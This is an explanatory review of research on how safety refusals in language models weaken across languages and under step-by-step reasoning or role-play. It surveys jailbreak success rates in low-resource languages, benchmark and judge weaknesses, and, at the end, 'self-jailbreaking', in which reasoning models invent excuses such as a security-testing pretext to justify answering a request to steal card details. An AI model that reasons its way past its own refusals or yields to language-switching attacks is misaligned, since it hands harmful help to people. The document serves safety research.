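# How reasoning and role-play affect the safety of language models across languages

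## What are the cross-lingual safety gap and reasoning elicitation?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon or help with stalking someone. This training works better in some languages than in others. The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference in how often a model gives harmful answers to the same requests in two languages, usually English and another. It tends to be widest for low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Javanese and Hausa, which have little text available for training. High-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, have much more.

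Reasoning elicitation is any prompt, setting or training that makes a model reason step by step before answering. Developers use it mainly to improve performance on hard math and programming problems. But it also adds text between a harmful request and the reply, and that text could widen the safety gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

### How models learn to refuse

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict text from a very large multilingual collection. It gains most of its abilities at this stage, including the ability to produce harmful material, but it doesn't learn to refuse reliably until a later phase. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this phase that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to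 imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model assigns each answer a score, r. For every pair of answers that a contractor has ranked, training minimises

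−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead of the rejected one. If contractors consistently rank a refusal above a set of bomb-making instructions, the reward model learns to score the refusal higher, and the language model learns to refuse.

The result therefore depends on which examples go into training. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and later developers deliberately added harmful requests. For Llama 3, Meta used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), those pairs included both adversarial requests and borderline ones, which look dangerous but are not. The borderline examples guard against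 over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests.

Very little of the early data came from outside English. InstructGPT's dataset was more than 96% English.

### Why the training may not carry over

Some of what a model learns in English transfers to other languages. For example, InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were rare in its training data. Refusal seems to transfer less well. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer to other languages", although some languages benefited from transfer while others needed more data of their own. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

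Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, explained the problem as a case of "mismatched generalization", a term from earlier work on why safety training fails. A model's abilities reach further than its safety training does. Pretraining may supply enough Zulu for the model to answer a question in Zulu, while the refusal examples contain no Zulu at all. There is also evidence that the preference itself is weaker. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones, and found a much smaller margin in lower-resource languages. (What goes on inside a model when it fails to refuse is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

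### The first measurements

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and labelled each reply by hand as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the instructions in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. It engaged with less than 15% in every high- or mid-resource language.

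The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is often compared with "under 1%" for English. It is the share of instructions that drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who can keep trying languages until one works. For a Zulu speaker who asks once, the relevant figure is 53%.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, challenged even the figures for single languages. They tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the answers "generally vacuous or incoherent". They argued that a harmful answer requires a model that is both willing to respond and capable of saying something useful, and that researchers had mostly measured willingness. Meta's testers similarly observed that attacks on Llama 3 in lower-resource languages could succeed, but that the output was often too poor to be of much use. Yong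 and colleagues had themselves noted that replies to an English jailbreak were more detailed. But they did not count every failure to refuse as a success. A reply also had to stay on topic and either encourage the harmful intent or propose at least one action that moved the user closer to the goal. The dispute is mostly about how dangerous the answers were, and less about whether refusals had become rarer.

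Another group's paper from the same month, *All Languages Matter* (2023), supported the finding. It compared four widely used models on XSafety, a multilingual safety benchmark, and found more unsafe answers in every non-English language tested than in English.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers ordinary users as well as attackers. It introduces MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). GPT-4 judged the replies after they were machine-translated into English. The shares of unsafe replies to the plain prompts were as follows.

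| Model | English | Other high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The common statement that low-resource languages are about three times as likely to draw harmful content comes from these figures. It compares them with high-resource languages other than English. Compared with English, the ratios would be about 24 for ChatGPT and 11 for GPT-4, but ChatGPT gave only two unsafe replies in English and GPT-4 only three. One more unsafe English reply would have cut ChatGPT's ratio from 24 to 16.

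Translation quality does not seem to explain the result. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. Resource labels vary between studies. Deng's group sorted languages by their share of a large web crawl and classed Bengali as low-resource, while Yong's group used a different scheme and classed it as mid-resource. Averages for "low-resource languages" from two studies may therefore cover quite different languages.

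### Less refusal and less relevance

A model that handles a language badly can fail in more than one way. It may answer a harmful request that it would have refused in English, or it may produce something beside the point. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, separated these failures by sorting replies to harmful prompts as harmful, harmless (meaning a refusal) or irrelevant. They then computed two rates:

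harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all replies)

GPT-4's harmful rate was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. Its instruction-following rate was at least 98% in every high-resource language, compared with 65% to 82% in the low-resource ones.

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, so it is higher than the attack success rate, which is the share of all harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. In Igbo, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 38% and a following rate of 72%. Multiplying the two gives an attack success rate of about 27%.

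Shen and colleagues also examined when the gap appears by comparing Llama 2 before any safety training with Meta's official chat version. The earlier model had a harmful rate of 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones, a gap of 3 points. In the chat version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, a gap of about 21 points. Safety training lowered the rate in both groups, but much more in high-resource languages.

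This result depends on the choice of measure. The chat version gave a relevant reply to only 36.8% of prompts in low-resource languages, compared with 90.8% in high-resource ones. Multiplying the averages as before gives a rough attack success rate of 21% in low-resource languages and 32% in high-resource ones. The gap reverses on this measure because the model so often failed to give a relevant reply in low-resource languages.

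Fine-tuning on safety data in more languages has had mixed results. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on translated safety data, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in high-resource languages but by only about 10 in low-resource ones. A reward model they trained on translated rankings picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. They concluded that the model had not learned the low-resource languages well enough during pretraining to learn safety in them. Deng and colleagues had more success with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it on only 500 examples across ten languages, and its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. ChatGPT's better existing knowledge of the languages, compared with the much smaller Llama 2 model, could explain the difference, but neither experiment tested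 that directly.

These models are now old, and the next section gives current figures, but the gap persists in newer models. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used MultiJail to test four open models from 2024 and 2025. They found that most non-English languages received weaker protection and lost more usefulness to safety training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), also describes the gap as persistent.

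### Reasoning traces, thinking modes and personas

The simplest form of reasoning elicitation is an instruction in the prompt. For example, a user who asks how many days separate 3 March from 12 April can add "think step by step". The model may then write that there are 28 days from 3 March to 31 March and 12 more to 12 April, so the answer is 40. The steps before the answer are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write such a trace without being asked.

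Some models, including Qwen3, which Yoon and colleagues tested, have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the trace on or off. The model works through the days in March and April before it replies when the mode is on, and replies "40" straight away when it is off. This setting is very useful for safety research because it lets researchers change the reasoning while keeping the model the same. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model would mix the effect of reasoning with every other difference in their training.

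A persona prompt tells the model to speak or act as a given character, as in "You are a lighthouse keeper in 1890. Describe your morning." Most personas are harmless, but Meta's testers listed personas and role-play, along with hypothetical scenarios, among the framings that could lead Llama 3 to break its safety rules. Personas are a separate factor from reasoning elicitation, since the model can play the lighthouse keeper with or without a reasoning trace, and they too may interact with language.

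### Compounding and cancelling

Suppose that reasoning makes a model somewhat less safe, and that asking in Swahili does too. Two such effects compound if together they do more harm than their separate effects predict. They cancel if one offsets the other. The definitions sound simple, but the verdict can depend on the arithmetic behind the prediction. Take these invented attack success rates:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
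|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 4% |
| Swahili | 10% | 15% |

Without reasoning, the rate is 2% in English and 10% in Swahili. With reasoning, it rises to 4% in English and 15% in Swahili. If the effects of language and reasoning simply added together, the rate for Swahili with reasoning would be 12%. The effects therefore compound, and the gap between the languages grows from 8 percentage points to 11.

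Reasoning doubles the English rate, and switching from English to Swahili without reasoning multiplies it by five. If these effects multiplied, the rate for Swahili with reasoning would be 20%. The actual rate is 15%, so reasoning has offset part of the relative language effect, reducing the Swahili-to-English ratio from 5 to 3.75.

Both calculations are valid. Percentage points reflect how many more harmful answers people receive. For every 1,000 harmful requests, reasoning yields 20 more in English and 50 more in Swahili. Ratios show how unequal the protection is, but they vary widely when the English rate is close to zero, as it was in the early studies. The two measures agree for some results. For example, if reasoning left English at 2% and lowered Swahili from 10% to 3%, the gap would shrink on both.

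Whichever scale a researcher prefers, the calculation needs all four cells of the table, so a study must vary both language and reasoning. A study that turned reasoning on and off only in Swahili would find a rise of 5 points, but not whether English had risen as much. If a study compared the languages only with reasoning on, it would find 4% against 15%, and researchers couldn't tell how much of that gap existed without reasoning.

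Deng and colleagues did so for a different pair of factors, language and a widely shared jailbreak instruction that relied partly on role-play. For GPT-4, the instruction raised the unsafe rate from 0.95% to 28.25% in English, and from 5.96% to 40.71% on average in the other nine languages. The gap grew from 5.0 points to 12.5, while the ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.4. Multiplying the ratios would predict an unsafe rate of 177%, which is impossible. With the same instruction and prompts, ChatGPT's gap narrowed slightly, from 9.6 points to 8.9. Because 72% of its English replies were unsafe with the instruction, there was little room for a higher rate in the other languages.

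## How large is the safety gap between languages today, and how well is it measured?

In studies from 2026, the safety gap between languages ranges from zero to more than 50 percentage points depending on the model, the languages and the prompts, so no single number describes it any more. Some models give harmful answers more often in English than in any other language tested. Some of this variation reflects real differences in safety, but some comes from how researchers measure it.

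### Models that are least safe in English

The largest of these studies, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), comes from Stanford University. The researchers sent the 315 MultiJail prompts, in English and nine other languages, to 16 closed models from five families. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 scored the replies from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

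| Model family | Configurations | Unsafe replies, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English prompts drew a higher share of unsafe replies than prompts in any other language. The Grok configurations, half of which are reasoning models, together gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts, compared with 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language. GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

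The figure of 22 overstates the number of independent cases, because the 16 Grok configurations come from only four models and the four DeepSeek configurations come from one. When the researchers counted each model once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. English was also the least safe language across all replies combined, but this was because of Grok's high rates of unsafe replies.

MultiJail's prompts were written in English, so they might work best in that language. To check, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a benchmark on which an earlier group had found more unsafe answers in every other language than in English. Again, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not specific to MultiJail, though which models show it seems to depend partly on the prompts. The researchers have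 no firm explanation, but they suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

An average rate can't show why a model failed. The model may be weak in every language, the language may be hard for every model, or one prompt may go wrong in one language. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses one set of exam answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are model configurations, the questions are prompts, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

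P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model's loss. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's robustness, meaning how reliably it gives safe replies in English
- δ, the amount by which that robustness rises or falls in another language
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English, which is high if few models handle it safely
- γ, the difficulty of the language across all models and prompts
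- τ, the prompt-specific gap, meaning any extra difficulty of one prompt in one language
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an invented example where θ is 2, β is 0 and α is 1, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has a γ of 0.5 and δ and τ stay at zero, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

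The data alone can't determine all of these values. If every prompt were harder in Swahili, either a single γ or 315 separate values of τ could explain it. The researchers therefore held τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts, chosen because they behaved most alike across languages. For the rest, they used a statistical assumption that pulls τ towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

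The estimates of τ depend on the anchors, and the share of faulty anchors varied widely in the researchers' simulations. When prompt-specific gaps ran equally in both directions, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When half of all prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% were faulty, worse than choosing at random. With a mixture like the one in the real data, the share ranged from about 3% to 27%. The individual values of τ are therefore less certain than the ranking of models, which hardly changed when the researchers altered the method.

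The estimates support the split between model families. Robustness was lower outside English for GPT and Claude, and higher for Grok and DeepSeek. But low-resource languages still had more prompts that were harder than in English after adjusting for the language's overall effect. Excluding the anchors, these made up 44% of prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Most of the variation was specific to individual prompts, so a developer could not find these failures by looking at averages for a language such as Javanese or a type of harm such as weapons.

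In low-resource languages, the same model was also more likely to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. A study that collects one reply per prompt will therefore be noisiest in the languages where the safety gap matters most.

### Small gaps in widely spoken languages

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) found a much smaller effect. It tested 14 models on prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, half of which added an appeal to authority. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive reply 0.5, and full compliance 0. For 12 of the models, the average score was 0.03 lower on the full four-language set than on English alone. Because the full set includes English, the drop from English to the other three languages is a third larger, about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest fall, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly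 higher on the full set than in English, in line with the Stanford result.

The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in all four languages, but only because the companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore don't measure how the models themselves would have replied. *AIR-BENCH Live* also includes no low-resource languages, so it doesn't test whether the filters work in them.

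Open models also differ widely from one another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for several of them on translated prompts. Olmo-32B gave harmful answers to 3.0% of prompts in Chinese, 25.1% in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian. Qwen-27B stayed below 0.5% in all three, so an open model can be safe even in a low-resource language.

### Larger failures in African and South Asian languages

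*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. The average attack success rate was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages (leaving out Xhosa, which some models did not complete). The average gap was 1.4 points, but it varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 13.9% in English and 32.6% in the African languages, while Grok 4's was 23.1% in English and 9.0% in the African languages. All three Grok models were safer in the African languages, which supports the Stanford finding for that family. DeepSeek 3.2 was less safe in them, which does not fit the Stanford pattern.

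The choice of languages may explain some of this. Swahili is the only African language in MultiJail, and it was one of the safer ones in *TukaBench*. On directly translated prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% in English and 11% in Swahili, but 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yoruba. A benchmark that uses Swahili to represent African languages would miss most of the gap between English and languages like Chichewa and Yoruba.

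The choice of prompts also matters. Akinode and colleagues used 100 translated prompts from JailbreakBench, an English benchmark, and 343 new ones about African settings, such as forging the results of a regional school exam. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote the new prompts in English, and native speakers then translated them and adapted the details for each language. These are the attack success rates for five of the models, with the figures for African languages averaged over all seven.

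| Model | Translated prompts, English | Translated prompts, African languages | Local prompts, English | Local prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 32.1% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 19.8% | 12.2% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that translated benchmarks understate the risk of deploying these models in Africa. The overall level of harm was indeed higher on local prompts for most of these models, but the gap between languages usually didn't grow, because the local prompts were much harder for the models in English too. The gap shrank for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o and reversed for DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the rise in English may come from how the researchers selected the prompts,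 since they dropped those that GPT-5.2 refused easily. Selection can't explain the whole rise, though, because GPT-4o's rate in English still rose from 3% to 23% when they adapted the JailbreakBench prompts to African settings without any such filter.

The most striking figures come from a much smaller study, *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. However, the English requests were blunt, while the others used local framings such as folklore or historical drama. Framing can weaken refusals on its own, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

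Faruna also identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a longer refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. Both choices would tend to exaggerate the gap. With only 14 requests, a single reply shifts a rate by seven percentage points. The result gives a reason to test these languages properly but doesn't reliably estimate the gap.

For South Asia, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models 500 prompts in 12 languages, on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. They found that a prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time.

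Agreement across all 12 languages is a very strict test, so this result sounds worse than it is. If each language independently produced a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A change from "safe" to "refusal" also counts as a disagreement, although neither reply is harmful. And because the researchers cut replies off at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), some stopped partway and were labelled "ambiguous".

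The share of unsafe replies ranged from 1.0% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, a small and fairly old model. These figures include factual errors as well as harmful compliance, because the instructions to GPT-4o defined factually incorrect replies as unsafe. A quarter of the prompts were harmless questions, so a model could be labelled unsafe for getting a simple fact wrong in Odia. *IndicSafe* also gives no rates for English, so it shows how unevenly models behave across Indian languages but not how much less safe they are than in English.

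Rates of unsafe replies are hard to compare across studies. Grok-3 was the safest model in *IndicSafe*, with 1.0% of replies unsafe, but one of the least safe in *TukaBench*, where it gave harmful answers to 32.8% of the English prompts. Many *IndicSafe* prompts invite an opinion or an explanation that a model can give safely, whereas *TukaBench* consists of requests for harmful help.

### Refusing and failing to understand

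Like Shen and colleagues, Akinode and colleagues counted refusals separately from irrelevant replies. They labelled each reply as jailbroken, refused or deflected, where a deflected reply neither helps with the request nor clearly declines it. Refusals fell from 78.1% of replies in English to 62.7% in the African languages, while deflected replies rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. The rise in deflected replies therefore accounts for most of the drop in refusals.

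The distinction can change which language looks safer. Native speakers labelled the replies of five models to a sample of 50 harmful prompts:

| Language | Refused | Jailbroken | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

The models had a lower attack success rate in Amharic than in Swahili, mostly because they understood Amharic poorly. They refused only a quarter as often in Amharic. This kind of safety may disappear as models improve. On the local Amharic prompts, the newer Grok 4.3 deflected less often than Grok-3 (27% compared with 50%) but gave harmful answers more often (18.4% compared with 13.1%). Better understanding does not always increase harmful answers. When the researchers mixed English into the African-language prompts, deflection fell, but harmful answers became more common for some models and languages and less common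 for others.

Deflection may reflect avoidance as well as incomprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands, so some of these replies may be polite ways of changing the subject. Harmless prompts test comprehension better, because a model has no reason to avoid them. DeepSeek 3.2 deflected 11% of the harmless prompts in English and 47% in Amharic, which suggests that it has trouble understanding Amharic.

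An experiment in Hausa shows how far this can distort a safety score. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before any extra safety training. The judge, a Gemini model, had only two labels for safety, "safe" and "unsafe", and the researchers counted every safe reply as a refusal. This gave Qwen a refusal rate of 100%, but the judge also rated 96.2% of the replies as low in quality, and many were not refusals. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model gave a rambling description of the shop.

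Fine-tuning the model on 3,000 human-corrected Hausa safety examples raised the share of replies to harmful prompts that the judge rated as medium or high in quality to 32%. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples raised it to 45%. Training on the smaller set also increased refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 40.5%. A further round of preference training brought these refusals down to 11%, but about 95% of the replies to harmful prompts were again of low quality. The refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 100% throughout, so it did not reflect any of these changes.

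Grok was least safe in English, and failure to understand prompts in other languages doesn't explain why. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model to look for Grok replies that showed it had misunderstood the prompt, and it flagged 2.2% of them. With those replies removed, the unsafe rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. Misunderstanding is probably a more serious problem for weaker models and for languages with even less training data.

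### Mistranslated requests

Translation can also change what a benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The raters found noticeable problems in 11%, even though human translators had produced them. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine.

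Errors like these can bias the results in either direction. If a mistranslation removes the harm from a question and the model gives an innocent answer, a judge may correctly mark the answer as safe, and the model will look safer in that language than it is. A judge may also mark a reply as unsafe when the translated question was harmless. GPT-5.2 labelled 57% of the replies to the Bengali car question as unsafe, which made the model look less safe in Bengali. Lemofouet and colleagues found that machine translation introduced a bias of its own by softening harmful language in Hausa, so they asked human editors to restore the original intent in 3,000 of their examples.

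Translation quality has little effect on average. It explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, which fits Deng and colleagues' earlier finding that machine translations barely changed ChatGPT's results. Poor translations mainly distort the extreme cases, which can mislead anyone who looks for patterns in the failures. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest prompt-specific gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. The 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps had an average τ of 4.02, but at least eight of them are the same hot-wiring question in different languages. Without those eight, the average falls to about 2.1, no higher than for discrimination.

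Even a perfect translation can miss cultural context. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had flawless translations but large safety gaps between languages, and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. For instance, a request for someone's US social security number may not look dangerous in a country with no equivalent. Some of the original English prompts were also questionable. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as mostly or entirely harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that answers this helpfully may score worse than one that refuses, even though the answer is harmless.

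### Judges that agree less in some languages

Almost all of these figures rely on a language model to judge the replies, and that model may have trouble with the same languages as the model it is judging. Akinode and colleagues compared the labels of their judge, GPT-4.1, with the majority view of three native speakers. The judge's labels matched the majority view on 80% of replies in Swahili, 70% in Hausa, 66% in Chichewa, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges matched it somewhat more often, at 68% and 70% on average.

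Other studies report better agreement. They usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. In *IndicSafe*, the kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. For GPT-5.2 in the Stanford study, the average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in Bengali, but 1.00 in Swahili. The Stanford study used only 30 replies per language and relied on Google Translate for most languages, so a translation error could have misled the human raters as well.

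Sorting replies into safe and unsafe is also easier than deciding whether an odd reply is a refusal or a deflection, which may be why agreement in *TukaBench* was so much lower. Even with two categories, results can depend on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge of the same replies, the unsafe rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That three-point difference is as large as the whole gap between languages in some of these studies.

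A judge can get the rates of harmful replies wrong and still measure the gap between languages roughly correctly, as long as it makes the same mistakes in every language. If it misses more harm in the languages it reads badly, it will understate the gap. In *TukaBench*, native speakers marked 32.7% of the sampled replies from five models as harmful. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the rate for the same models averaged about 18% on the full set of prompts. The judge's error doesn't explain all of this difference, because the prompts were not the same, but the human figure was higher for all five models. The annotators labelled no English replies, so we don't know how much a more accurate judge would widen the gap.

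## Does step-by-step reasoning make a model more or less likely to refuse?

The first evidence that reasoning could weaken refusals is older than reasoning models themselves. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, put 200 harmful English questions to three versions of GPT-3, with and without an instruction to think step by step. They then labelled each answer by hand as encouraging or discouraging the harmful behaviour. These are the shares that discouraged it:

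| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% |

The paper reports that harmful answers rose by an average of 19.4 percentage points, but almost all of that rise comes from text-davinci-003, because the two older models rarely refused even without the instruction to reason. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on the same underlying model as text-davinci-002 but used a newer form of reinforcement learning, which seems to have produced most of its refusals. Telling the model to reason step by step undid nearly all of that improvement.

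This may have had as much to do with how the answers began as with the reasoning. A refusal normally comes in the first few words, and these answers began with talk of steps instead. Models trained to reason are a better test. Reasoning makes many open models more likely to answer harmful requests, but some more likely to refuse. Almost all of this evidence is in English.

### Evidence that reasoning weakens refusal

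The cleanest comparison is between the same model with its thinking mode on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three sizes of Qwen3, using 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. (The "8B" in a model's name means it has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.) A safety classifier from Meta judged the answers.

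| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

With samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of up to about 3 points, so the result for the 14B model is weak. The other two differences are much larger than that.

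If a model starts giving more harmful answers, it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or more willing to answer everything. To tell which, a study has to include harmless requests too. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that look dangerous. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether most of each 32 were refusals.

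Thinking left the majority verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the verdict changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly moved towards answering, so they gave more harmful answers but refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests. No model clearly improved on both counts, so thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, with little sign that it made them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

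The two studies agree on the direction of thinking's effect on Qwen3-8B but report different rates. With thinking on, the model gave harmful answers to 41.4% of WildJailbreak requests in Mao and colleagues' study, while Ri and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85.7% on the same benchmark. Mao's group counted only answers with harmful content, whereas Ri's group counted every answer that was not a refusal. An answer that engaged with the request but gave only harmless generalities would count as a successful attack only in Ri's study.

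### Models that reason their way to an answer

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training problems are harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested models before and after extra training on mathematics, science or programming problems, using the 313 harmful prompts in Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT benchmark. Attack success rates rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95%.

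In many of the failures, the trace contained an excuse that the user had not given. One model, asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, first wrote that this was a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and gave a plan. In other traces, the model assumed that the request was for a story or for research. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of justification that an attacker would normally have to write. They found no such phrases in the 1,000 training examples of one of the models, s1.1, so it had not simply copied them.

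The models could still recognise harm. When researchers asked three of them directly whether the same prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning trace.

To find out what the excuses did, Yong and Bach looked at s1.1's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found one direction in the activations that tracked compliance and another that tracked how harmful the model rated a request. In 102 hand-checked cases, the excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, both scores barely changed. Strengthening the perceived-harm direction after an excuse brought refusals back.

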